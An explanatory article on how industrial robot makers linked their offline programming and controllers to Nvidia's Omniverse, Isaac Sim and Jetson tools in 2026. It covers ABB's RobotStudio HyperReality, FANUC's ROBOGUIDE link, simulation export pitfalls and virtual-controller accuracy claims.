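# Industrial robot makers and Nvidia's Omniverse and Isaac tools: the March 2026 announcements and what they take in practice

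## What was announced in March 2026 and the tools involved

In most factories, an industrial robot is a jointed arm that stands in a fixed place and repeats a programmed movement, such as welding a seam or moving parts from a conveyor to a press. In March 2026, around the time of GTC, the chip company Nvidia's annual conference in San Jose, five large makers of these arms announced or showed work that ties their products to Nvidia's software and computers: FANUC and Yaskawa of Japan, ABB Robotics of Switzerland, KUKA of Germany and Universal Robots of Denmark. Some of this work uses simulation to let engineers build and test a robot installation on a screen before they build it on the factory floor. The rest puts small computers in or beside the robot to run AI models, so that the arm can react to what its cameras pick up. The industry sells both as "physical AI", meaning AI that perceives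 the physical world and acts in it through a machine.

### The arm, the controller and the program

A typical arm has six joints, each with its own motor, and a tool such as a gripper or welding torch at the end. A nearby cabinet, called the controller, holds the computer and power electronics. It runs the program, calculates how far each joint must turn to move the tool along the programmed path, and drives the motors. Without added sensors, the controller has no information about the parts being worked on, so if a bracket lies two centimetres to the left of its programmed position, the gripper misses it.

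Engineers can write the program at the robot or away from it. At the robot, they use a teach pendant (a handheld terminal) to "jog" the arm in small movements to each position and store it. Away from the robot, they use offline programming software on a PC, with a 3D model of the arm. The robot makers supply this software, including FANUC's ROBOGUIDE, ABB's RobotStudio and Yaskawa's MotoSim.

The arm is often the easier part of a robot installation, or cell, which also needs fixtures to hold the parts, feeders, conveyors, sensors, safety guarding, and signals to coordinate the equipment. Setting up a new cell commonly takes weeks, largely because the equipment is first used together on the factory floor. Positions taken from a drawing turn out slightly wrong, a cable snags, or the gripper marks the part, and every correction requires another trial run. Systems that pick randomly piled parts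 out of a bin are especially hard to set up. According to FANUC (2026), they used to need considerable time and expertise on site, with much trial and error on real parts. Changing a working cell causes similar problems, which KUKA's *From Lab to Factory Floor* (2026) attributes to extra configuration time, scarce expertise and fragmented tooling. ABB Robotics (2026) said that in electronics, several variants of one device can each require a different production method and more debugging. All three companies sell a remedy, but none says how many days or weeks the work takes, so the percentage savings in set-up time that ABB promises have no stated baseline.

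Virtual commissioning is an attempt to move this work off the factory floor. Engineers test the cell and its programs in simulation before they install the equipment. They use a digital twin, which is a virtual copy of a product, a cell or a whole production line, to try out changes before making them. Robot makers offered this well before 2026, and a fairly plain 3D model is enough to check whether an arm can reach a point without hitting the fence. Training AI requires a more realistic simulation. Simulated pictures used to train a vision model need to look like the factory, and a simulated plug needs to jam like a real one if a robot is to learn to insert it.

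The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how a robot behaves in simulation and how it behaves in the factory. ABB Robotics defines it rather narrowly, as the failure of simulation to match real lighting, materials and environments. The gap also includes differences in motion, since a simulated arm may take a different path around a corner than the real arm, or finish its cycle half a second early. It includes differences in contact as well, because the effects of friction and flexible materials are hard to calculate. A supplier can narrow one of these differences without narrowing the others, so there is reason to ask which ones a claim to have "closed the gap" covers.

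### What each Nvidia tool does

Nvidia's product names overlap, and the announcements use them loosely. The products are easier to tell apart when each is treated as a step in one job. The example here is a cell in which a robot arm has to pick metal brackets out of a tray.

The job starts with a description of the scene. OpenUSD (Universal Scene Description) is an open format for describing 3D scenes and exchanging them between programs. Nvidia's *What Is Isaac Sim?* credits it to the film studio Pixar. The bracket, the tray, the lamps and the arm may come from different design programs in different formats, and converting them to OpenUSD puts them in one scene that other software can open. A design drawing alone is not enough, because it usually lacks the part's weight, its surface friction, or which way a joint turns. Nvidia calls models that include such properties "SimReady". FANUC America's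 *FANUC Accelerates Physical AI in Industrial Robotics, Leveraging NVIDIA Technologies* (2026) lists a wide range of FANUC robots as available in this form, so an engineer using one of them doesn't have to model the arm.

The Omniverse libraries, which are software components that other companies build into their own programs, then simulate how the scene looks and behaves. In a technical post after GTC, Nvidia described three of them: ovrtx renders images and simulates sensors such as cameras, ovphysx calculates how objects move and collide, and ovstorage connects the simulation to a company's existing file stores. A program that uses them first loads the OpenUSD scene. Until the test ends, it then repeatedly advances the physics by a small time step, reads the new positions and velocities, and renders what the camera would see. In Nvidia's sample code for the renderer, one time step is a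 sixtieth of a second.

Nvidia had previously offered Omniverse mainly as a complete framework, so a company with its own simulation program would have had to rewrite much of it. With libraries, ABB can keep RobotStudio and call Nvidia's renderer from inside it. Other vendors of factory software have done the same. AZoRobotics' *Visual Components Launches FactoryLens, Extending its Collaboration with NVIDIA* (2026) reports a September example, a viewport (the window that displays the 3D scene) that runs on the Omniverse libraries inside Visual Components' existing simulation platform. At the time of GTC, the three libraries were in early access, so their interfaces could still change between versions. Nvidia planned a stable production release for later in the year and said its industrial partners were "starting to adopt" the libraries, in pilots or early production integrations.

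Isaac Sim is Nvidia's robot simulator and runs on the Omniverse libraries. An engineer imports the arm and the tray, assigns materials, switches on the physics and places the virtual cameras. Isaac Sim can then produce synthetic data, such as thousands of images of the brackets in varied lighting, colours and positions, each labelled with the bracket's location. Engineers can also use it to test the robot's real control software (software-in-the-loop) or real control hardware (hardware-in-the-loop) against the simulated cell. Nvidia distributes Isaac Sim free under the open-source Apache 2.0 licence, but a software company needs a separate licence from Nvidia to ship the Omniverse Kit framework with it as part of a product.

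Isaac Lab, which grew out of Isaac Sim, trains the robot's behaviour. It runs many simulated copies of a task at once, and in each copy a policy (a model that turns sensor readings into movements) tries to grasp the bracket. Reinforcement learning scores each attempt and adjusts the policy to raise the score, while imitation learning trains it to reproduce recorded human demonstrations. A robot that follows the same weld path all day gains nothing from a learned policy, so its owner may want only the simulation.

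After training, the model has to run in the factory. Nvidia's Jetson family of small computers is made for this; Orin is the older generation and Thor the newer. A Jetson module in or beside the controller takes in the camera image and outputs a grasp position or a movement without sending the image to a data centre. Running the model on site like this is called edge inference.

Cosmos and GR00T also appear throughout the March announcements. Cosmos is a family of AI models that generate synthetic scenes and video for training. GR00T is a robot foundation model, a large model that developers train on many tasks and then adapt to a particular job.

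### From Tokyo in December to San Jose in March

Some of these links predate the March announcements. RoboticsTomorrow's *Yaskawa Electric’s Next-Generation Industrial Robot with AI and Autonomy* (2024) shows that by April 2024, Yaskawa's Motoman NEXT, a robot series for tasks that vary, had a control unit running on Jetson Orin. At its 2025 Paris conference, Nvidia described Universal Robots' AI Accelerator, a developer kit, as built on Jetson AGX Orin. ABB had put Jetson in its mobile robots but not in its arm controllers.

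FANUC announced its partnership with Nvidia on 1 December 2025 (Chiang and Hsiao, *Fanuc to collaborate with Nvidia on AI-equipped industrial robots*). The demonstration followed within days at the International Robot Exhibition in Tokyo, held from 3 to 6 December (SoftBank, 2025). FANUC later said it had taken robot motions from ROBOGUIDE into Isaac Sim there and reproduced the real robot's paths and cycle times. It also showed an arm that moves out of a person's way, using a Jetson module for the AI computing.

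ABB Robotics followed on 9 March 2026, a week before the conference, announcing that it was building the Omniverse libraries into RobotStudio. The product, RobotStudio HyperReality, was due in the second half of 2026, and selected customers, including the electronics manufacturer Foxconn, were already testing it.

Nvidia, FANUC America and Universal Robots all made announcements on 16 March, the day of the opening keynote. Nvidia published an overview of the robotics field. FANUC America announced that FANUC would use Isaac Sim, the Omniverse libraries and Jetson across its robots and ROBOGUIDE, and referred back to the Tokyo showing for availability. Universal Robots (2026) launched the UR AI Trainer, a system for recording human demonstrations that it developed with the data company Scale AI. Its main exhibit used physical arms for a smartphone-packaging task. Next to it, visitors could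 try a virtual version of the task, built in Omniverse and Isaac Sim, by steering two simulated arms with handheld devices that pushed back when the arms touched something.

KUKA followed on 19 March by announcing KUKA AMP, a planned software layer between AI agents and robots. KUKA presented it at Nvidia's conference and mentioned digital twins and simulation, but did not name any Omniverse, Isaac or Jetson component in the announcement.

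### What Nvidia said on 16 March

Most later coverage repeats a statement from Nvidia's press release, *NVIDIA and Global Robotics Leaders Take Physical AI to the Real World*. Nvidia (2026) said that FANUC, ABB Robotics, Yaskawa and KUKA "are integrating" the Omniverse libraries and the Isaac simulation frameworks into their virtual commissioning products, to develop and validate robot applications and entire production lines. It said the four companies are also integrating Jetson modules into their controllers. Nvidia put their combined install base at more than 2 million robots.

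Universal Robots is not in that group. Nvidia listed it among the companies "building on" its platform, next to humanoid makers such as Figure and Agility, and mentioned it again as a partner of Skild AI, which develops general-purpose control models for robots. This wording is looser and doesn't commit Universal Robots to any particular product. The company's own announcement is consistent with that, describing a demonstration in simulation and an intention to explore Nvidia's blueprint for generating training data.

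The 2 million figure needs care. An install base counts robots that the makers have sold and customers have put to work, so an arm that has welded car doors since 2012 is in it. KUKA alone counts more than 550,000. The number describes how large a market the four companies already serve. Nvidia gave no figure for robots, cells or customers that use its tools, and for the simulation tools a count of robots would be the wrong measure anyway, since engineers use them at a desk. ABB's 60,000 RobotStudio customers are closer to the population that might adopt such software, and in March nearly all of them were still waiting for the release. (Nvidia also mentioned 2 million robotics developers in the same document, which is an unrelated count.)

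The phrase "are integrating" describes work still in progress. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, similarly spoke of "working with" the robot makers on integration in his keynote (Manufacturing Dive, 2026). SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia builds partnerships in effort to connect AI-driven robots* (2026) went further, describing the tools as "already being implemented", and gave the 2 million as a worldwide total without linking it to the four companies. The Robot Report's *NVIDIA works with global robotics leaders to make physical AI a reality* (2026) stayed closer to the original and attributed the purpose of the work to Nvidia.

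Nvidia's wording on Jetson also changed. On 9 March ABB was only "assessing the potential" to put Jetson into the controller of its arms. A week later Nvidia listed ABB among the four companies integrating it, and a week after that Nvidia's *Into the Omniverse* said the four "have also integrated" it. ABB's statement is the safest guide to its controller, because ABB decides what goes into it. Yaskawa has integrated Jetson into at least one product line, as Yaskawa Motoman's *YNX1000* page offers a controller with Jetson Orin inside. Yaskawa's simulation link is weaker. Yaskawa Motoman's *Physical AI* describes its YNX Robot Simulator as working "alongside" Isaac Sim, which suggests that the two programs exchange data rather than one being built into the other.

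The release ends with a disclaimer that many of its products and features are offered only on a "when-and-if-available basis". Such disclaimers are routine for listed companies, but this one is also accurate. The news from Japan in July was still partly about intentions, with Nvidia (2026) announcing that FANUC and Yaskawa "intend to join" a coalition around its Cosmos models.

In the table, "planned" stands for work that Nvidia described as under way in March, without a product, pilot or demonstration from the maker.

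| Maker | Own software | Nvidia simulation tool | Simulation status, March 2026 | Jetson status, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FANUC | ROBOGUIDE | Isaac Sim | Demonstrated | Demonstrated |
| ABB Robotics | RobotStudio | Omniverse libraries | Piloted | Under assessment |
| Yaskawa | YNX Robot Simulator | Isaac Sim | Planned | On sale |
| KUKA | KUKA AMP | Omniverse libraries | Planned | Planned |
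| Universal Robots | PolyScope | Isaac Sim | Demonstrated | On sale |

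## Building the virtual robot cell in ABB's RobotStudio

RobotStudio HyperReality, the extension that adds Nvidia's Omniverse libraries to ABB's offline programming software, does not appear to have gone on general sale by early December 2026. This description of how to build a cell with it is therefore based on what ABB and Nvidia have said about its design, and on the parts ABB has already shipped in the ordinary version of RobotStudio.

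A small example shows what the extension is for. Suppose a robot has to pick up shiny steel clips, each 20 mm long and 6 mm wide, lying loose in a shallow tray. A camera above the tray photographs them, vision software works out where one clip lies and which way it points, and the arm picks it up and presses it into a plastic housing.

### What the ordinary program models

ABB launched RobotStudio in 1998. To build the clip cell in it, an engineer loads a model of the arm and imports CAD models (digital design drawings) of the gripper, tray and fence. Importing these files can depend on the licence. In a thread on ABB's user forum, *Does robot stuido not support 3dsmax biped steps anymore*, a customer who could no longer import certain files learned that STEP, a common CAD exchange format, isn't included by default and that buyers must request it.

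The engineer then marks targets, which are positions and orientations for the gripper, and joins them into a path. RobotStudio turns the path into a program in RAPID, ABB's robot language, and plays it back. It calculates whether the arm can reach every target, whether anything collides and how long a cycle takes. It can also model energy use and the effect of the payload, according to ABB's *RobotStudio®*. According to ABB's *RobotStudio desktop app*, the simulation runs on a virtual controller, a copy of the software that runs the real robot.

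For the clip cell, the simulation shows that the arm can reach all four corners of the tray and that the gripper clears the rim. But the simulated clip lies exactly where the engineer put it, so this doesn't test whether the robot can locate it.

On a real line the camera has to find the clip, and ABB's *Closing the ‘Sim-to-Real’ gap* lists the obstacles: light that changes through the day, unpredictable reflections, parts that arrive out of line, and sensor noise or distortion. A lamp reflected in the steel might leave a white patch that hides one edge of the clip, so that the vision software reports the wrong angle and the gripper closes on a corner. Ordinary RobotStudio gives no warning of this, because it plans around shapes and movements. It can draw a lit and shaded view, and even show the cell in a virtual reality headset, but those views are meant for judging the layout, and a vision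 engineer needs to know what a particular camera would record. The omission hardly matters for an arm that has no camera and whose parts sit in a clamp.

### The product, the surroundings and the robot

ABB describes HyperReality as three digital twins that run together, one of the product, one of the lighting and camera (the "photometric environment") and one of the robot. ABB names the kinds of information in each twin but does not give a full list of inputs, so some of the data described below is inferred from what any renderer or physics engine would need for the clip cell.

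The product layer starts from the CAD model and the manufacturing tolerances, and adds materials, surface texture and weight. The engineer can take the shape from the designer's file. The surface is harder to reproduce, because a parts list may describe both polished and brushed clips as "steel", though they look very different in camera images. Someone has to look at real clips, preferably from more than one batch.

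Tolerances matter because a CAD model normally shows the part at its intended size. If the clip is 6 mm wide with a tolerance of 0.1 mm either way, real clips can be up to 6.1 mm wide. A gripper with a 6.05 mm slot fits the clip in the CAD model but jams on the widest real ones. ABB says the product layer uses tolerances but doesn't explain how they enter the simulation. An engineer can also check for this problem by modelling the clip at its smallest and largest permitted sizes and testing both.

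ABB also says the system can "infer how to interact with the product" from this data. It doesn't explain how, and weight and texture alone don't determine where a gripper should hold the product. Until ABB shows otherwise, whoever builds the cell should expect to choose the gripper and the grasp point.

ABB includes light levels, reflections, shadows and the camera in the surroundings layer. For the clip cell, the engineer would enter the position, size, brightness and colour of each lamp, any window nearby, and the finish of the tray, because a glossy tray reflects light onto the underside of the clips. The camera needs a position, a lens, a resolution, an exposure time and an estimate of its noise. The manufacturer's data sheet covers the lens and resolution, but the engineer has to measure the light at the tray, which may not be possible yet in a new building.

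With that information, Nvidia's RTX rendering technology calculates how the light reaches the camera. The engineer could find the white patch on the clip at this stage, then try a larger, softer lamp or tilt the camera by ten degrees, without buying the lamp or the camera. The scene can also supply synthetic data for the vision software.

How closely the rendered picture has to match the real one is an open question. ABB Robotics published images of the same cell in ordinary RobotStudio, in HyperReality and in a photograph. The HyperReality images look far more like a factory than the ordinary RobotStudio ones, but they do not show that vision software makes the same mistakes on a rendered clip as on a real one. The engineer needs those mistakes to match, and can test this by running the same software on both clips and comparing the positions it reports.

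The last layer, **the robot**, covers the arm's mechanical structure, dynamics, sensors and control logic. An engineer who uses an ABB arm starts from ABB's model of it and adds what is specific to this cell: the weight and balance of the gripper, the exact point between its fingers that the program steers, the program itself, and the signals the controller uses to trigger the camera and wait for an answer.

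ABB's account can mislead existing customers because it presents the virtual controller as what distinguishes HyperReality from conventional simulation, although ordinary RobotStudio is already built on that controller. A current user would mainly gain the lighting and camera, along with a fuller description of the product. The virtual controller's benefit is also limited to ABB's own arms. According to ABB's *Release Notes for RobotStudio SDK 2026.4* (2026), that version lets developers write add-ins that turn a simulation of another maker's robot into a program for that robot. Such a simulation uses general instructions, such as a straight-line move to a point, and does not run ABB firmware.

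Running the three layers together can reveal faults that involve more than one of them. For example, if the arm swings back over the tray before the camera has finished its exposure, the arm's shadow falls across the clips. Simulating the motion alone would not reveal the problem because nothing collides, and still pictures of the tray would not include the arm. To detect it, the engineer needs the arm's real timing and the lighting in the same scene.

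ABB argues more broadly from this that product designers, automation engineers and AI specialists can work in a shared model at the same time instead of one after another. If the designer changes the plating on the clip, the vision engineer can try the new surface that week without waiting for the first samples. This is plausible, but someone has to keep the model up to date. If nobody enters the new plating, or the new lamp that a technician fits a year later, the twin will gradually stop matching the real cell.

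### Moving the cell into Omniverse

In March Nvidia said that HyperReality exports a "fully parameterized robot station" into Omniverse as a USD file, with the robots, sensors, lighting, kinematics (how the joints connect and move) and parts. ABB's virtual controller then drives the robot there. If users have to export the station again each time they move something in RobotStudio, such as a tray, the rendered scene may not match the current layout.

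The export that customers can already use is much more limited. ABB's *Release Notes for RobotStudio 2026.2* (2026), for a build dated 27 May, lists USD as a new format in the Export Geometry command, available with a separate licence called "CAD Converter USD Export". The command writes .usda, .usdc or .usdz files, and only .usdz can include textures, the images that give a surface its appearance. ABB doesn't mention joints, sensors or lamps when describing this export, so an engineer should expect to get the shape of the cell and have to add the rest.

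Several kinds of data can be lost when a model is moved from CAD or robot software to a simulator, and most of these losses leave a file that still opens and looks reasonable.

An exported robot arm can look right on screen but lack the joints it needs to move. OpenUSD can describe joints, but the exporting program has to write them. Blender, a free 3D modelling program, exports a robot's shape and animation to USD but none of the joints and rigid bodies that Isaac Sim needs, according to *Blender to Isaac sim*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum. The advice there is to use Blender for the appearance and import the links and joints from a URDF file, a text format that describes how a robot's parts connect. An engineer can check the exported arm by commanding each joint to turn by a known angle. An arm without joints stays still or falls apart when the physics simulation starts.

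RobotStudio itself has had a related fault in a different export. Until version 2026.2, the files it wrote for path-planning software could lack kinematic data for palletising robots, tool names, and the list of robot links to check for collisions with each other. Users had to notice any missing data themselves.

**Solid surfaces and weight.** A simulator needs a collision shape for each object, usually simpler than the visible one, so that it can calculate contact quickly. Nvidia's *Tutorial* on exporting robots explains that USD makes no distinction between the two kinds of shape. An object takes part in collisions only if it has a particular physics property attached, and its visibility is a separate setting. A tray without that property looks normal, but the clips fall through it. Nvidia's *cad to robot simulation asset pipeline* (2026) also lists mass and inertia among the data that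 a CAD model needs before simulation. Missing weights are harder to spot than missing surfaces because the simulator may fill in a default, so the engineer has to check the values against scale readings.

**Materials.** If the surface data is lost, the clip may appear in the simulator as matt grey plastic, which anyone would notice. A clip that is only slightly too dull is worse, because the error is easier to miss and removes the reflection that the simulation was supposed to reveal. One possible cause is NormalizeMaterials, an import setting added in ABB's November developer kit. It adjusts materials to RobotStudio's standards so that they look better in the 3D view, which helps with a layout drawing but could harm a camera test. A sensible check is to photograph a real clip under the real lamp, render the same view, and compare the bright areas.

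**Units and axes.** CAD programs usually measure in millimetres, while a USD file records how many metres one of its units represents. If the importing program ignores that record, it may read the clip's 20 mm length as 20 cm, which is ten times too long. The mistake is obvious if only the clip is affected, but if the whole cell is enlarged, including the camera, the rendered picture looks almost exactly as it should. The error is then easier to detect in the physics, because a clip that should take about 0.14 seconds to fall 10 cm takes about 0.45 seconds in the enlarged cell. A mix-up over which axis points upward is easier to see, because the cell lies on its side.

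Nvidia has added tools for some of this. Nvidia's *Kit 110.0 Release Notes* (2026), from February, describes a choice of upward axis for STEP files, a log of the settings and warnings for each conversion, and size checks that users can write themselves. For the clip cell, such a check could reject any clip that isn't close to 20 mm long. Nvidia's *Kit 110.1 Release Notes* (2026), from April, describes a further check that finds and repairs Windows-style file paths, which can keep a scene's parts or textures from loading on another operating system.

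A cell's position can cause trouble as well as its size. A user report on Nvidia's forum, *Geometry Distortion Occurring in USDZ Import in Isaac Sim*, links distorted shapes to their distance from the scene's origin, the zero point of its coordinates. The likely reason is rounding, because graphics software often stores positions as 32-bit numbers, and at 100 km from the origin neighbouring values are about 8 mm apart. A factory model that uses land-survey coordinates can easily place a cell that far out. Moving the cell to the origin before export avoids the problem.

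An exported mesh has one fixed shape, so the 0.1 mm tolerance on the clip's width is lost unless someone stores it as an extra attribute or exports several versions of the part. Engineers are least likely to notice this loss because the scene looks and moves right and passes every test. The only dependable check is to compare the scene with the drawing and ask which dimensions vary. ABB's product layer is supposed to include tolerances, so a prospective buyer could reasonably ask to see where they appear after the export.

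### What ABB has shipped

ABB Robotics still has until the end of December to deliver the full release it promised. Its article on the three layers can give the impression that the product is already out, because it refers to "the launch" and describes the functions in the present tense.

The other evidence suggests that HyperReality was still to come. In May, ABB's comparison of RobotStudio licences did not include it. In late August, ABB still listed its main functions under "coming to RobotStudio": realistic simulation, synthetic data, virtual commissioning that includes the camera, and AI model training. By then, ABB and Nvidia had published a joint white paper on the method.

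GTC Berlin, Nvidia's European conference in October, would have been a natural place to announce a release, but according to Automation World's *ABB Robotics Launches Blueprint For Physical AI Education At NVIDIA GTC Berlin* (2026), ABB's news there was a programme of training, certification and research in physical AI. On 5 December, *NVIDIA expands Isaac robotics platform with new humanoid reference design* (Rojas, 2026) reported that ABB "is integrating" the Omniverse libraries with HyperReality, much the same wording as in March, and mentioned no launch.

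The most recent and most concrete sign came on 20 November, when ABB built version 2026.4 of the software development kit that programmers use to write add-ins for RobotStudio. This version adds two licence features, HyperRealityLocal and HyperRealityAIVision. A licence feature is a label that lets the software check what a customer has paid for. Companies don't usually add these for a product they have shelved, so a release may be close. The names also suggest that ABB could sell the vision functions separately, and that at least one version will run on the customer's own computer. The labels don't show that the product is on sale, and ABB has not attached a price or a date to either.

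If HyperReality runs locally, some customers will need new hardware. For ordinary RobotStudio, ABB recommends a gaming graphics card from any leading vendor, and 8 GB of memory is the minimum. Nvidia's RTX renderer needs an Nvidia RTX card, and a detailed scene is likely to need considerably more memory.

A manufacturer who doesn't want to wait can build part of the same setup today. The 2026.2 export provides the shape of the cell, and Isaac Sim is free to use. The engineer has to add the lamps, camera, materials and collision shapes by hand, and import the arm's joints from a URDF file. That is enough to study reflections on a steel clip. But the simulated arm isn't connected to ABB's control software unless somebody builds that link, so its path and timing are only approximate.

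## Making the simulated robot move like the real one

An arm imported into Isaac Sim from a URDF file has the right shape and joints, but it follows a slightly wrong path and arrives slightly early or late because the robot program doesn't fully specify the motion. A typical instruction gives a target, a speed, and how closely the tool has to pass the target before it turns towards the next one. The motion planner in the robot's controller works out the rest, including how hard each joint can accelerate and what curve the tool follows between moves. Each maker has its own planner and keeps the details secret, so a general simulator can only approximate them.

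Suppose the program specifies a straight 500 mm move at 1 m/s. An arm that speeds up and slows down at 5 m/s² takes 0.70 seconds. At 4 m/s² it takes 0.75 seconds, about 7 per cent longer. On a 100 mm move the arm never reaches full speed, and the difference grows to 12 per cent. A real arm's acceleration limits depend on its payload and how far it is extended, so no single acceleration figure is right for a whole program.

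The simulated path differs from the real one mainly at corners. To save time, robots usually round off a corner instead of stopping at it, which engineers call blending. If the tool leaves the first line 50 mm before a right-angled corner and joins the second line 50 mm after it, a circular arc passes 20.7 mm from the corner and a parabola passes 17.7 mm from it. Both curves satisfy the program, but a simulator that uses the wrong one misplaces the tool by 3 mm, which is enough for it to fail to detect a collision with a clamp.

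### Running the maker's own software on a PC

Car manufacturers ran into this problem in the late 1980s, when simulators modelled the arm with textbook equations and figures from the robot makers' data sheets. According to Dassault Systèmes' *RRS (Realistic Robot Simulation) In a Nutshell*, even careful tuning did not make these models accurate enough for car plants, which need the fastest possible output from the smallest possible floor space. Bernhardt and Willnow's *Cost Reduction via Accurate Controller Simulation* (2002) reported that several attempts to re-model the robots' behaviour had failed because the controller software was too complex, and that the only approach that worked was to use the original software.

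The industry therefore agreed on a standard that lets a simulator use a maker's motion software without the maker having to reveal how it works. Fraunhofer IPK's *Realistic Robot Simulation (RRS)* describes the main calls. The simulator starts a copy of the controller with INITIALIZE and gives it the arm's starting position with SET_INITIAL_POSITION. It passes a target with SET_NEXT_TARGET, then calls GET_NEXT_STEP repeatedly. Each call returns the next point on the path, and the simulator moves the 3D arm there. The project aimed for joint errors below 0.001 radians and timing errors below 3 per cent, according to Dassault Systèmes.

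This first standard, published in 1994, covered only motion. The simulator still had to imitate everything else in the program, such as an instruction to wait for a signal from the gripper. A second standard, first published in 2001, covers almost the whole controller. Software of this kind is a full virtual controller that reads the actual robot program, handles the signals and plans the motion on a PC. It also reproduces the small delays while the controller interprets instructions and passes signals internally.

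General simulators can still use the makers' software in this way. RoboDK's *Realistic Robot Simulation (RRS)*, for example, describes an add-in that connects RoboDK's offline programming software to a maker's motion module. In *Advances in Robotic Simulation Deliver More Bang for the Buck* (Manji, 2000), the president of a software company already claimed that the black-box modules came within 98 per cent of the real robot on cycle time and motion planning.

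Virtual controllers also have drawbacks. Malik (2025), in *Virtual Robot Controllers for Enhancing Reliability in Industrial Robot Commissioning*, linked Universal Robots' virtual controller, URSim, to a Siemens simulation of an assembly cell for hospital-bed parts. Every simulated robot needed its own virtual controller, so a cell with four robots would need four running at once, each with its own network address. Malik found the method practical but reported no measurements comparing path or cycle-time errors with and without URSim.

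Keeping the virtual controller in sync with the simulator is also difficult. According to Dassault Systèmes, some virtual controllers advance only when the simulator's clock does, while others, like KUKA's, run at least partly in real time. If the simulator needs two seconds to calculate one second of activity in a detailed scene, a controller running in real time gets ahead of the simulation.

### FANUC's link between ROBOGUIDE and Isaac Sim

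FANUC America did not explain in its March announcement how ROBOGUIDE would connect to Isaac Sim. In the version FANUC showed in Tokyo in December 2025, ROBOGUIDE calculated a motion, and Isaac Sim imported it and replayed it in a more realistic scene. That is enough to check a fixed cycle, but a user who wants to move one target has to recalculate the motion in ROBOGUIDE and import it again. A recorded motion also can't adjust if the simulated camera finds a part in a different place.

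FANUC announced a live connection on 15 May 2026. In its first mode, the user works in Isaac Sim while ROBOGUIDE runs in the background:

1. The user presses a jog key on a teach pendant connected to ROBOGUIDE. The pendant can be a real one or a virtual one on the screen.
2. ROBOGUIDE calculates how the arm should move, with the control algorithms that real FANUC robots use.
3. ROBOGUIDE passes the motion to Isaac Sim over a direct connection that stays open throughout.
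4. Isaac Sim moves the 3D arm and calculates how the surroundings respond and what the sensors would record.
5. The user stores the position, continues until the program is complete, and runs it in the same scene.

FANUC does not specify what data passes between the two programs, but it may resemble the data used in a similar arrangement for KUKA robots. There, a simulation package built on the Unity game engine exchanges joint values and on/off signals with KUKA's virtual controller in real time, according to the package's manual page, *KUKA (Pro)*.

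The fourth step can still introduce errors. Isaac Sim can move a joint with a simulated drive that pulls it towards the commanded angle like a damped spring. If the drive's stiffness is set too low, the arm lags behind the path that ROBOGUIDE calculated. FANUC's ready-made robot models may well have suitable settings, and an engineer can check by recording the joint angles in both programs during a fast move and comparing them.

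In May, FANUC said that robots in Isaac Sim have "identical trajectories and cycle times" to real machines, and that this removes the sim-to-real gap. FANUC's *ROBOGUIDE and NVIDIA Omniverse* says in one place that simulated times and paths "closely match" real ones, which is more cautious and easier to believe. FANUC published no measurements with either statement. Even if the motion matched exactly, the simulation would still differ from reality in lighting and contact.

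According to the same product page, the integration is "now available" and works with existing ROBOGUIDE projects without changes. That puts FANUC ahead of ABB, whose HyperReality was still unreleased according to the latest information. The page doesn't specify whether "available" refers to the live connection or to the earlier import of finished motions, so a buyer would need to ask FANUC.

FANUC also says that the combined system supports reinforcement learning, which can involve hundreds or thousands of simulated robots. If each robot needed its own copy of ROBOGUIDE, training would take a huge amount of computing power. FANUC has not said how it avoids this problem. One plausible compromise is to train the policy on an approximate model of the arm, then test it on a single simulated arm that ROBOGUIDE controls.

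In the second mode the user works in ROBOGUIDE, and Nvidia's PhysX engine calculates the physics of loose parts in the background.

### Is ABB the only maker with the real firmware?

ABB Robotics said in March that it is the "only robot manufacturer" whose virtual controller runs the same firmware as the physical one. ABB contrasts this with the many simulation tools that approximate a robot's timing, acceleration and path. That is fair to say of general simulators, but ABB's main competitors also have virtual controllers.

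FANUC's claim to use the "same control algorithms" as its real robots is weaker than ABB's if read literally. FANUC could have rewritten the algorithms for a PC, so its wording doesn't establish whether the simulator runs the same firmware as the robots.

KUKA's documentation is a more serious problem for ABB. KUKA calls its virtual controller, OfficeLite, "nearly identical" to the system software of its KR C4 and KR C5 controllers. Each release of that software is available in OfficeLite with every function except connecting to physical equipment. Recent versions come as a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer with its own operating system. Finished programs transfer to the robot unchanged.

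Yaskawa's wording is harder to interpret. *MotoSim EG-VRC* describes a "complete simulation of robot software" on a PC, with system configurations equivalent to those of the real controller. That could mean the software itself or an imitation of it. Yaskawa Motoman's *Robot Programming Simulator* describes a virtual controller with accurate cycle times and the same pendant interface as the real robot, which would be true in either case.

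Some outside evidence comes from Dassault Systèmes, which says virtual controllers built to the second standard contain the complete controller software. It lists modules from KUKA, Kawasaki and Nachi, and test versions from FANUC and Yaskawa.

ABB's "only" could still be right in a narrow sense, for example if ABB alone compiles both versions from exactly the same code. But ABB doesn't define the term that way, and the claim is hard to accept as it stands, given the documents above. It isn't a good reason for a buyer to choose ABB over KUKA.

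The real firmware doesn't guarantee the right cycle time either. On ABB's user forum, Yu compared a real ABB 360 robot with the same system in RobotStudio and found the simulated one 15 per cent faster. Someone replied that the difference should be only a few per cent and asked for the program and both cycle times. One unexplained case is little evidence of how common such errors are, but ordinary modelling mistakes can cause them. If the engineer enters a 1 kg gripper as 0.5 kg, the firmware will plan for the wrong load. If the real gripper takes 0.3 seconds to close and the simulated one closes instantly, each simulated cycle will be 0.3 seconds too short.

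The best check is to run one program on both controllers, with the same software version and payload settings, and record the joint angles as well as the total time. The total alone can be misleading, because a slow move and a missing wait may cancel out.

### What KUKA and Yaskawa have said about Nvidia's tools

Nvidia named KUKA and Yaskawa alongside FANUC and ABB in its March statement, but neither KUKA nor Yaskawa has published as detailed an account of its simulation link as FANUC has.

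KUKA has published the least. *NVIDIA Ecosystem Accelerates Real-World Physical AI Deployment* (Tidwell, 2026), a round-up of GTC, mentions only KUKA AMP from the company. KUKA's *iiQWorks.Sim* describes the company's current simulator, which can check cycle times and carry out virtual commissioning, but doesn't mention Nvidia. When Nvidia announced its next round of robotics software in Berlin in October, it listed KUKA among the European companies building on its platform, but Rojas's account doesn't name a KUKA product or say how KUKA uses the platform.

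KUKA's clearest connection to Omniverse is its subsidiary Visual Components. The company has belonged to the KUKA Group since 2017, according to Plant Automation Technology's *KUKA and Visual Components Drive Next Era of Simulation-driven Automation* (2026). Its Omniverse-based viewport, FactoryLens, can also export a factory layout to OpenUSD. AZoRobotics reports that the company's technology chief called FactoryLens a "first step" and that the company hopes to support other uses later, including virtual commissioning with cameras.

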